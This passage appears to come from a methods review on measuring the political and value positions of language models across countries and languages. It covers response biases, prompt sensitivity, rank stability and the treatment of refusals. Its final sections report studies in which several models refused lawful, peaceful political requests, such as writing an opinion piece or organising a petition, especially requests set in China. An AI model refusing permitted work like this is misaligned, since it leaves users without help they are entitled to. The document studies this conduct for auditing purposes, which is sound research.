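Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and attitudes to risk, so their percentages don't transfer directly to political questionnaires. Political questionnaires may well have a similar problem, though, because the bias concerns how respondents use the answer format, and they use the same kinds of scale. The bias also appeared in choices between gambles, which contain no statements to agree with. The questionnaires that auditors borrow do little to guard against it, since all 19 World Values Survey items on what is justifiable run in the same direction, as do the 36 statements of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.

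On the other hand, personality items may be a poor guide to political ones because many of them make little sense for a model. A model that has to rate "I like to go to parties" may just give a default response. A statement about courts or borders doesn't presuppose a body, and developers may have trained the model on that subject. The size of the bias also varied by domain, averaging 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality instruments.

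Evidence from moral questions suggests that models' answers contain something stable besides style. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models about up to 105 short stories in six languages, balancing the wording and the order of the answers. They then removed the pattern of judgments that all models shared in each language. For 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the most similar remaining pattern came from the same model in another language. About five would be expected by chance. Style probably matters less for political questions on which developers have trained their models, and more for vague statements about values. An auditor can test this by applying the equations above to a balanced political questionnaire.

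### Response styles and language

Response styles can also vary with the language of the prompt. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, used classification questions about legal texts to test five models for agreement bias. A neutral version offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked yes-or-no questions about whether the first label was right, whether the model agreed that it was right, or whether the model disagreed.

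In English, the models answered "no" in the plain yes/no version 31 to 203 per cent more often than they had chosen the second label. Braun concluded that the models tend to answer "no" whether that means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. In German, for example, the number of "no" answers rose by 220 per cent in one model and fell by 24 per cent in another.

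The "disagree" version only weakly supports a general preference for "no". In that version "no" means that the first label is right, but Braun compared the number of "no" answers with choices of the second label. All five models answered "no" less often than they chose the first label, and all five answered "yes" more often than "no". The English results would therefore be explained equally well if every yes/no wording moved the models towards the second label. The contrast between languages is also uncertain, because the German and Polish questions came from different datasets than the English ones.

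Huang and colleagues used the same stories in every language, so their comparison is cleaner. They asked both whether an act was wrong and whether it was right, and defined the bias as half the difference between the two questions in the share of replies that called the act wrong. In all 48 combinations of model and language, the bias was towards "no", and it averaged 0.11. With a bias of that size, a model that calls an act wrong in 60 per cent of replies to "Was it wrong?" does so in 82 per cent of replies to "Was it right?". More than half of the variation in this bias was specific to the pairing of model and language. An auditor therefore can't measure a model's bias in English and subtract it from the model's Chinese answers.

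A "yes" can also have opposite meanings in two languages. When an English question negated an adjective, as in "Wasn't what he did wrong?", 97 per cent of the usable replies used "yes" to mean that the act was wrong or "no" to mean that it wasn't. Only 21 per cent of replies to the corresponding Chinese questions followed this rule, and the rest used the words the other way round. An auditor who translates such a question and scores "yes" the same way in both languages will misread most of the Chinese answers.

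Response style is often hard to distinguish from opinion in such data. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that the balance of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral replies depended on the prompt language in all the models it tested. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, models rated political figures more positively on average in Arabic and Chinese than in other languages, and least positively in Russian. The models may use the rating scale differently in each language, or their descriptions of these people may be more favourable in some languages.

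### An agreement index that measured the trait

An auditor can miscalculate agreement bias even with reverse-keyed items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė made such an error in the first version of *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) and corrected it in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026). In both studies, they told models to answer a workplace survey as particular Lithuanian employees and compared the models' answers with those of 263 real employees.

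The original index of agreement was the average answer to forward items minus the average answer to reverse items. In the equation of Meyer and colleagues, this difference is 2(θ − m), which depends on the trait but not on the bias. A respondent who answers 4 to everything gets an index of 0, while one who answers 5 to forward items and 1 to reverse items gets 4, the highest possible value. The corrected index is the mean of the two averages minus the midpoint of the scale, which gives 1 for the respondent who always agrees and 0 for the consistent one.

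The first version also compared recoded human answers with unrecoded model answers. Together, these errors made GPT-5.4 mini look 1.29 human standard deviations more inclined to agree than people. After the corrections, the difference was 0.21. An auditor can catch both errors by running the analysis on an invented respondent who agrees with every statement.

In the corrected data, people chose an end of the scale in 27 per cent of their answers, while the median text-generating model did so in only 3 per cent. People chose the midpoint 21 per cent of the time and the median model 38 per cent. Models typically agreed less than people did with forward items and more with reverse items, as expected if they gave milder answers to both. The models were imitating employees, so their answers might be less mild without a persona.

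### Corrections and their limits

Balanced keying, the use of equal numbers of forward and reverse items, removes a bias that affects both kinds equally. It doesn't work if a model misreads the reverse items. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's data, Microsoft-Decision-1, a model that returns a probability for each answer instead of text, gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average rating of 3.86, compared with 1.86 for people. Almost all of the model's apparent agreement came from the reverse items. The formulas would count such misreading as bias and place the model's trait too close to the midpoint.

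Balanced keying also fails to correct for extreme and midpoint responding. If a model with a trait of 4 halves its distance from the midpoint, it answers 3.5 to a statement and 2.5 to its reverse, and the formula gives 3.5 instead of 4. Balanced keying doesn't correct for trained self-presentation either. A model that has learned to describe itself as tolerant will agree with tolerant statements and reject intolerant ones, and the formula counts both as part of the trait. This habit may really come from the model's country of origin, but it doesn't have to match what the model does in other tasks. Contreras reverse-keyed about half of his statements, yet the models' descriptions of their own caution correlated at −0.14 with the caution that people saw in their writing.

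Writing good reverse items takes a lot of work, so Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items instead. Nobody has tested this on models, and reversing the scale on every item did not solve the problem in their data. They also found that a model's bias was less stable between questionnaires and tasks than within one questionnaire. Auditors should therefore estimate the bias from the questionnaire they are using rather than from another test.

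Rotating the options means asking each question with the answers in different orders and averaging the results. This stops a position bias from favouring one end of the scale, but the bias still pulls the average towards the middle. Suppose a model's true position is 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, but it picks the last option 10 per cent of the time regardless of content. It averages 4.1 when "5" comes last and 3.7 when "1" does, for an overall average of 3.9. If it picks the last option 30 per cent of the time, the overall average falls to 3.7. Rotation also has no effect on preferences for particular words. Huang and colleagues found that models favoured the option that repeated the term in the question, as well as the one listed second.

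Standardising within each respondent means subtracting the respondent's average from each answer and dividing by the standard deviation of their answers. If one model answers 5, 4 and 3 to three items and another answers 4, 3.5 and 3, both get 1, 0 and −1. This removes any difference in level or spread, whether it came from response style or from values. If all the items measure support for state authority in the same direction, standardising removes the overall level of support that the auditor wanted to compare. Standardised scores, including those of Haslett and colleagues, show only which items a model rates above its own average. Standardising doesn't remove a bias in a single item, such as a badly translated statement, and it can't be done for a model that gives every item the same answer.

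Anchoring vignettes keep the differences in level that standardising removes. *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses* (King, 2007) presents the method, which King and three co-authors had published in 2004. Respondents rate short descriptions of fictional people as well as themselves. Suppose a vignette describes Ana, who thinks the police should need a court's permission to ban a protest. Model A rates Ana's support for state authority as 3 and its own as 4, while model B rates them as 2 and 3. Both place themselves one step above Ana, so the gap between their own ratings may come from how they use the scale.

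The correction assumes that respondents judge themselves by the same standards they apply to the fictional characters. Researchers usually encourage this by matching the characters' age and sex to the respondent's, but Grol-Prokopczyk found in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* that this sometimes seems not to work. *Anchoring vignette*, a master's thesis from the University of Illinois, tested the correction on personality questionnaires with people in China and the United States. No published study appears to have tried it on language models. The assumption could easily fail for them, because a model that has learned to call itself politically neutral may always give itself a 3 while using the whole scale for Ana and the other characters.

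Finally, an auditor can drop rating scales and ask the model to choose between concrete options. This prevents extreme and midpoint responding, but a model may still prefer option B because of its label. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, models answered balanced gambling tasks no more consistently than balanced questionnaires. Changing the format can also change the ranking of the models, as it did when Contreras used scenarios instead of statements. A choice shows only relative preference, so a model that picks public order over free speech every time may value both highly or neither.

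Huang and colleagues had more success with choices between two complete statements, such as "I support what she did" and "I oppose what she did". They used both wordings of each question and both orders of the answers, making four versions per item. Across stories, the resulting judgments correlated at 0.92 with those the same models expressed in free sentences. The two methods therefore rank the stories in nearly the same order, but their averages could still differ, so an auditor who compares countries should also check that the gap between them is similar in size under both methods.

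## Random variation and prompt wording: is a model's position stable enough to compare?

A model's score can change when an auditor repeats a question, rewords it, lets the model answer in free text or makes the question part of a larger task, even if the language and response scale stay the same. These changes distort a comparison between countries only if they shift some models' scores more than others, because equal shifts cancel out. The auditor therefore needs to know how large the uneven shifts are relative to the gap between countries.

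### Why repeats cannot replace items

When an auditor compares models on their average scores, the error in each average has four parts:

error variance = σ²_item / I + σ²_wording / W + σ²_both / (I × W) + σ²_repeat / (I × W × R)

I, W and R are the numbers of items, wordings and repeats. The first variance measures how much the differences between models depend on the item, the second how much they depend on the wording, and the third how much they depend on the particular combination of item and wording. The last measures the random variation between a model's answers to an identical prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) breaks down the error of AI benchmarks in a similar way, with judges in place of wordings. Two models that answer the same questions have to differ by about 1.96 × √(2 × error variance) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

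Suppose that the four variances on a five-point scale are 0.60, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20.

| Items | Wordings | Repeats | Answers per model | Error variance | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.145 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.060 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.017 | 0.36 |

Repeating each item a thousand times hardly helps, because R appears only in the last term. Asking a hundred items once each gives a much better comparison with a hundredth of the answers. Most of the remaining error then comes from the wording, and only more wordings can reduce it. The item term doesn't count as error for a claim about ten specific questions, but it does for a claim about a model's "values", because that claim also covers questions the auditor did not ask.

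Repeating a question can add little information. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave most of their models 225 scenarios 30 times each at temperature 0, producing 6,750 answers per model. The answers to each scenario were nearly always the same, so a typical model's answers carried only as much information as 227 independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between repeated answers to the same item, n repeats are equivalent to n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent answers, which never exceeds 1/ρ. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on programming tasks. Even at 0.59, unlimited repeats of an item would be equivalent to only 1.7 independent answers.

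A model's average score over many items is more stable than its answer to a single item. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers 50 models and a set of questionnaires that repeat some items. When the models got three items again with an identical prompt, only 70.5 per cent of their answers matched exactly. For another 35 repeated items, the models' average scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.915.

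Repeating a prompt also can't show how much its wording matters. In a pilot reported in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a model scored 20 texts twice and gave identical scores, for a reliability of 1.000, but both runs used the same instruction wording. Lowering the temperature to 0 can also hide uncertainty. If one model prefers "agree" by 51 to 49 per cent and another prefers "disagree" by the same margin, their positions look firmly opposed at temperature 0 even though their preferences are nearly the same.

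An auditor still needs two or three repeats to measure the random variation. Smaller gaps take more items to detect. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) calculates that 107 everyday scenarios per person are enough to estimate how often that person's choices favour each value. With 107 independent answers, a share near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 31 points for ten answers. Detecting a difference of three points takes about 1,000 items, according to a calculation by Miller that Didenko and colleagues cite.

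### A noise-to-signal ratio for ten survey questions

Nguyen and Ahmad tested whether the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map can tell models apart at all. They put each question to 12 models under 30 system prompts, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as a typical person or a world citizen. They also repeated each question ten times with one fixed prompt. For every pair of model and question they then computed

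noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the standard deviation over the ten repeats, σ_prompt the standard deviation over the 30 prompts, and σ_culture the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means that the variation within one model is larger than the spread between models.

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs with enough valid answers (42 per cent), with a maximum of 5.56. The abortion question was the least reliable, with a median ratio of 1.38. A change in tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. Stability did not follow origin. Among the Chinese models, Qwen2.5-3B had a ratio below 1 on every question and moved at most 0.11 units with tone, while Yi-6B had a ratio above 1 on nine questions out of ten.

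The ratio has serious weaknesses as a test of whether models can be compared. Its denominator depends on which models the researcher includes. Suppose three models average 5, 5.5 and 6 on a question, and one of them has a combined noise of 0.6. The spread is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.2. Adding a fourth model that averages 9 raises the spread to 1.8 and lowers the ratio to 0.33, although the first model is as noisy as before. The ratio also becomes very large if all models hold the same position, even when every answer is precise.

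The numerator is also too broad. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts prompts as variants of one another only if they all measure the same construct. An instruction to answer as a world citizen could reasonably lower the national pride a model expresses, so a change in that answer need not be noise. The national pride question had the largest share of models with a ratio above 1 (64 per cent), but the published summary doesn't show how much the world-citizen prompt contributed.

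The ratio compares the noise in a single answer with the spread between models' averages, so a ratio above 1 doesn't show that two models' averages are indistinguishable. If the 30 prompts were independent, averaging over them would reduce the noise from wording to less than a fifth of its level in a single answer. The real reduction is smaller because prompts in the same tone shift answers in the same way.

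Nine of the 12 models were small downloadable models with at most eight billion weights, and their median ratio was 1.05, against 0.46 for the three hosted models. The 42 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about the large models that most people use now. Larger models do not always have lower ratios, however. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's did so on two.

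The study is most persuasive on the narrower point that a coordinate from one prompt does not establish a model's position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated homosexuality differently under 25 of the other 29 prompts than it did under the first. The standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of these changes were probably small, but an auditor who used only one prompt could have reported any of the ratings.

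### Stable ranks on 224 scenarios

Didenko and colleagues tested whether models stay in the same order when conditions change. They wrote 224 scenarios, each with two defensible choices, and scored each model on two axes by how often it chose the emancipative option on one and the secular option on the other. The scenarios cover seven themes and put the model in four roles: giving advice, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf and judging another person's behaviour. The 20 models include DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Max from China and GigaChat and YandexGPT from Russia. Eleven of them also answered the scenarios in Russian translation, and in English at the temperature their vendors recommend.

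Scores varied greatly with the model's role and the scenario's topic. Averaged over all models, the share of emancipative or secular choices was 57.3 per cent when the model acted as an agent and 79.7 per cent when it judged someone else, a difference of 22.4 points. The difference between scenarios about science and scenarios about family was 20.7 points. The Russian translation changed scores much less, by an average of 2.9 points on the emancipative axis and 3.6 on the secular axis.

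To measure how far the order of the models stayed the same across conditions, the researchers used Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), with a correction for ties. Here m is the number of conditions, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared deviations of the models' rank totals from their mean. If three models rank 1, 2, 3 in one condition and 1, 3, 2 in another, their totals are 2, 5 and 5, so S is 6 and W is 0.75. W is 1 when the rankings are identical and averages 1/m when they are random, so the baseline for each value below depends on the number of conditions.

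| What changes | Models | W, emancipative axis | W, secular axis | Average W by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role (4) | 20 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.25 |
| Theme (7) | 20 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.14 |
| Language (2) | 11 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.50 |
| Temperature (2) | 11 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.50 |

All eight values are higher than 95 per cent of random rankings would produce, but that is only weak evidence that rank order holds. On the secular axis, the rankings in two different roles correlate at only 0.35 on average. Because different roles use different scenarios, even perfectly stable models would reach only about 0.56, but the observed figure is well below that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, while some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places.

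Such shifts can reverse a comparison between countries. When the models acted as agents, DeepSeek V3.2 chose the second option, which usually carried the emancipative or secular answer, in 67.9 per cent of cases and GigaChat 2 Max in 51.8 per cent. When they judged other people's behaviour, GigaChat chose it more often, in 83.9 per cent of cases against DeepSeek's 75.0 per cent. An auditor who compared one Chinese and one Russian model could therefore get either result, depending on the role they chose.

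The main weakness of the design is the position of the counted answer. The options always appeared in the same order, and the counted answer came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify. Suppose one model chooses the second option in 70 per cent of scenarios, regardless of their content, and another does so in 50 per cent. The first model would score about 67 per cent on the classified scenarios and the other 50 per cent, and the first would stay ahead in every role, theme and language. Their ranking would be stable but would measure only position bias. The second option was also longer on average and more often hedged, so a preference for cautious phrasing would have the same effect.

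Option order can't explain all of the variation, because scores changed by more than 20 points between roles even though the order stayed the same. The researchers also mention a pilot that found no substantial order effect, but they did not record its size or which models it tested. It is therefore unknown how much of the difference between models comes from a tendency to choose options by their position. Running every scenario in both orders would settle this at twice the cost, and the researchers plan to do so for some of the models.

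These results are compatible with those of Nguyen and Ahmad. An average over 112 scenarios per axis is steadier than answers to ten questions, and most of the models here are larger. These results also come from a single prompt template, so they don't show the effect of rewording. Together the two studies suggest that large differences between models can persist when conditions change, but that auditors should not interpret a model's exact score or a small difference in rank.

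### Forced choice and free writing

Both studies made models choose from a list, which users seldom do. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects the answers. Of 12 earlier studies that gave models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, ten had used prompts that forced a choice. Without such a prompt, none of the ten models tested picked a valid option more than 76 per cent of the time.

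The researchers then compared forced multiple-choice answers with free text from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both long since superseded. They elicited the free text with ten prompts, such as a request for a blog post that takes a clear stance on the statement. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. Neither model did the reverse on any statement. Noise alone would produce changes in both directions, so a response style is a likelier explanation. The models may have agreed too readily in the multiple-choice format or disagreed too readily in free text, and the comparison can't show which.

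GPT-3.5's positions still depended on the wording of the prompt when it answered in free text. On 13 of the 62 statements, it agreed under one writing prompt and disagreed under another, compared with 23 statements when the multiple-choice question was reworded.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the multiple-choice test by citing Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on many different political tests. This finding supports the claim that most models lean left. It doesn't show whether Chinese models lean less far left than American ones, because two models can both lean left on every test while the one that leans further left changes from test to test.

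In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used writing tasks instead of statements. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as a request for an essay or a rap, from prompts that users had sent to chatbots. They then combined the issues with 1,000 of the templates and tested eight models from late 2024. Another model labelled the stance of each text and rarely confused support with opposition. Each model took one stance in at least half of its texts on at least 70 per cent of the neutrally phrased issues. With so many templates, an auditor can therefore estimate a model's usual stance well, even though single texts vary.

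The models' stances were also almost identical, with an average divergence between any two models of at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. By far the largest differences were on internet restrictions in China, where Qwen 2.5 was often neutral and the others critical, and on China's political system, which Qwen mostly wrote about positively. Neither difference would have been visible in an average over all 212 issues. Qwen was the only Chinese model family tested, so the result may be specific to its developer, Alibaba. Lim and Röttger later used the same kind of task.

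When a model answers in free text, a labeller has to decide what stance the text takes. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compares three ways of getting a model's view of politicians' posts: a multiple-choice question, a reply and a comment. The methods sometimes disagreed because the model had written about a side issue, or because the labeller could read the text in more than one way. Disagreement between formats therefore does not prove that the model's stance is unstable.

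The labelling model can also affect rankings. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B had the highest bias score of the tested models with closed answers (16.4 per cent) and the lowest with open answers (1.4 per cent). Part of the drop may come from the labelling model, which tended to label uncertain answers "unknown". Using both formats, as *Framing the Narrative* (2026) does for political questions, lets an auditor check whether a gap depends on the answer format.

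### The task around the question

The purpose of a text can affect a model's choices more than the phrasing of the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries, for example which has the more interesting culture or is more democratic. The models chose either with no stated purpose or while preparing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted only choices that stayed the same.

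They compared every pair of contexts for each model and question, making 300 comparisons, and found a significant change in the models' choices in 37 per cent of them. The rate was also 37 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B alone. They tested smaller changes on that model too. Rewording the prompt produced a significant change in 10 per cent of comparisons, and varying the temperature did so in 5 per cent, the rate expected by chance. These percentages count detectable changes and don't measure their size.

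In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money. Their overall ranking of the outcomes was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the strength of their preferences varied with context. The researchers used the choices to calculate how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. An auditor can thus rely on a finding that models rank saving lives above receiving money, but not on a precise exchange rate between them.

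Much of the context effect would cancel out in a comparison between models from different countries, because all five models moved in the same direction. They moved towards poorer countries of the Global South when they wrote a video script, and towards richer countries when the prompt gave no purpose. The rest would not cancel out, because some models changed more often than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B in 15. The developer's country did not determine the direction of the preferences. On matters of taste, Qwen, Mistral and Claude all leaned towards the Global South, although they come from three different countries.

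In a side experiment on the emotions and personality traits in models' writing, Trhlik and colleagues found an average concordance (W) of 0.66 between contexts and concluded that no ranking of the models was independent of context. Didenko and colleagues found values between 0.50 and 0.74 for roles and themes and concluded that the ranking held. Trhlik and colleagues compared their figure with 1.0, which would mean perfect stability, while Didenko and colleagues compared theirs with chance. The models in Trhlik and colleagues' study also differed far less, typically by 0.3 percentage points, so tiny shifts were enough to reorder them. An auditor who reports concordance should therefore also report how far apart the models are.

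### Do questionnaire answers predict behaviour?

If questionnaire answers predicted what models write, an auditor could use a short questionnaire in place of thousands of writing tasks. Most of the evidence so far suggests that they don't. Chetvergov and colleagues, cited by Didenko and colleagues, had 14 models complete a standard 40-item value questionnaire and respond to situations in free text. The median correlation between a model's rankings of ten values in the two formats was 0.04. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between the values that models expressed and their choices in a donation task. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites further work in which models' stated and revealed preferences differed substantially.

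A Swiss comparison comes closest to ordinary politics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares models' positions on actual referendums with their answers to 67 policy questions from the voting advice website Smartvote, which 184 members of parliament had also answered. The models looked progressive on the questionnaire and centrist on the referendums. Both cover Swiss policy, so the difference can't come from comparing unrelated subjects. But a referendum bundles a goal with costs and legal details, and a person can also favour a goal and vote against a particular bill.

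Noise in either measure lowers the correlation between them, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the questionnaire is at fault. If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a perfect underlying relationship appears as a correlation of √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5. That much noise could not lower it to 0.04. If Chinese models score higher than American ones on a questionnaire about state authority, the auditor therefore has to test separately whether they also write more favourably about the state.

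## Refusals, evasions and missing answers

When a model refuses a question, the auditor has no stance to score, as with a blank answer in a survey. But the developer may have trained the model to refuse because of a country's laws, so an auditor who deletes refusals may delete evidence of how the model's country of origin shaped it.

Survey researchers have a similar problem in authoritarian states, where people may skip questions about the regime because an honest answer is risky. Shen and Truex's self-censorship index compares the nonresponse rate for questions about the regime with the rate for harmless political questions. *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* examines how well such rates reveal hidden opinions. Nonresponse rates can miss people who protect themselves by giving the answer the government wants, and a count of refusals can miss models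 that give that answer instead of refusing.

### What happens when an auditor drops refusals

The table gives invented results for three models that each got 100 questions about whether a government had acted rightly.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Refused | Favourable share, refusals dropped | Favourable share, refusals all unfavourable | Favourable share, refusals all favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
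| American model | 54 | 36 | 10 | 60% | 54% | 64% |
| Chinese model J | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Chinese model K | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% | 20% | 70% |

Dropping refusals makes J look the same as the American model and K look 20 points less favourable to the government. But if J would have sided with the government on 40 of the 50 questions it refused, its share would be 70 per cent, more than the American model could reach under any assumption, and dropping the refusals would have hidden the difference. If K would have sided with the government on 48 of the 50 it refused, its share would be 68 per cent, and dropping the refusals would have reversed the difference.

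The last two columns give the lower and upper bounds on a model's share of favourable answers. These are F/N and (F + R)/N, where F is the number of favourable answers, R the number of refusals and N the number of questions. To bound the gap between two models, the auditor subtracts the second model's upper bound from the first's lower bound, then the second's lower bound from the first's upper bound. J's share minus the American model's is therefore at least 30 − 64 = −34 points and at most 80 − 54 = +26 points. This range is 60 points wide, which is the sum of the two refusal rates, so the bounds are of little use for models that refuse often. If both bounds on the gap are above zero, the first model is more favourable whatever the auditor assumes about the refusals.

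The bounds rest on the assumption that a model has a position on every question it refuses to answer. But the model may have no stable position, and the user receives only the refusal. The auditor should therefore report the refusal rate separately, alongside the bounds. The same applies to value questionnaires, since models also refused some items in the audit by Haslett and colleagues.

One audit shows how much the treatment of refusals can affect the results. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models invented breaches of international law, each in two versions with the aggressor and victim swapped. Another model scored how unequally the two answers treated the countries, from 0 to 15. For countries in conflict or tension, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B had the highest average, 4.96. Its average fell to 3.56 without the pairs that contained a refusal, and to 3.27 without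 those in which the model dismissed the scenario as false. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions, which counts as equal treatment. Its low score therefore doesn't show that it would treat the countries equally if it answered.

### Refusal rates by origin and language

Pan and Xu wrote their 145 questions in June 2023, all in the form "Please tell me about ...". They took the subjects from events that China had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. These include the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo and the Great Firewall. The 30 less sensitive subjects include Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and a law against domestic violence. Because Pan and Xu chose mostly sensitive subjects, their results don't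 show how often the models refuse ordinary political questions.

The panel had four Chinese and five American models. Seven dated from 2023, and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, from 2025. The researchers asked nearly every model each question in 100 conversations. They counted a response as a refusal if it was under about 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". The classifications from this rule matched those of human and model coders more than 90 per cent of the time.

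| Model | Refusals, Chinese prompts |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% |
| Five American models | 0 to 2.8% |

Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between the two groups of models. That gap narrowed considerably on less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model, derives from a version released before China's Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation making models more restrictive, but Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it is less restrictive.

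The evidence on answer length is weaker than the evidence on refusals. Pan and Xu report that Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even after they excluded refusals. The figures in their supplement give averages for these answers of about 360 Chinese characters for the Chinese models and 510 for the American ones. Most of the gap comes from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000 characters per answer. Without it, the American average is about 390.

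Comparing each model's answers across sets of questions is more informative. BaiChuan, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek gave answers to the full set that were 20 to 31 per cent shorter than their answers to the less sensitive questions. The American models' answers were 1 to 12 per cent shorter, and ChatGLM's were 2 per cent shorter. Three of the four Chinese models therefore seem to write less on sensitive subjects even when they do answer.

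The researchers also measured how often responses were completely inaccurate, meaning that they lacked the key facts. An answer about the reporter Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she was a journalist and had been arrested. The rate was about 22 per cent for DeepSeek, about 8 per cent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, and 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models. BaiChuan's rate appears to be a share of all its responses, most of which were refusals. If so, about 21 per cent of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate.

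Inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question, as when a model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Some left out the main point, such as a description of internet regulation that didn't mention the Great Firewall. Others were invented, such as one model's description of Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. An invented answer may be a way to avoid the subject or an ordinary error by a model with little information about it, and it's impossible to tell which from the text alone.

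### The same request in China, abroad and in an invented place

Liu and colleagues asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. In each request, an "ordinary citizen" who supported or opposed a government policy wanted either to organise other people, for example in a petition or a strike, or to write an opinion piece alone. The 216 prompts covered 18 policy topics, each set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, with only the names changed.

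| Refusals, English prompts | China | Foreign democracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 73.6 |
| Average of these four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 62.1 |
| Average of four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 22.9 |

The Chinese models refused 28.5 per cent of requests set in invented places, close to the rate for foreign democracies, so naming a place doesn't by itself explain the result.

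Doubao's results show why it helps to compare requests that differ only in the country they concern. The model refused 98.6 per cent of requests about China and 61.1 per cent of the same requests about a democracy. An auditor who looked only at the first figure would mistake much of Doubao's general caution for protection of the Chinese state. That caution raises both rates, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The remaining difference is 37.5 points, close to the maximum of 38.9 possible given the refusal rate for democracies.

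Country of origin can't explain all of the 62.1 points, because the American models also refused more requests about China. The two groups' gaps differ by 39.2 points. American developers have no Chinese regulator to satisfy at home, so their models' refusals need another explanation. The refusals may be meant to protect users, since organising a protest is more dangerous in China than in France. The experiment can't test this because all its foreign settings were democracies. If an auditor added Vietnam or Russia and the Chinese models refused requests about those countries nearly as often as requests about China, concern about authoritarian states in general would be the better explanation.

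Models from other countries also refuse questions about their home country more often than other questions. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and DeepSeek and Qwen when asked about people born in China. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters switched on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Extra caution about domestic politicians can thus come from a company's own policy as well as from the state.

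The kind of activity mattered too. The next table gives the Chinese models' refusals in English, averaged over the three settings.

| | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Write an opinion piece alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organise other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help one person criticise it. Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors are more concerned about collective action than about criticism. Three of the four models could distinguish requests to mobilise people from solitary criticism. When Liu and colleagues asked them only to classify the requests, they labelled solitary criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time, so confusion doesn't explain why the models refused so much of it.

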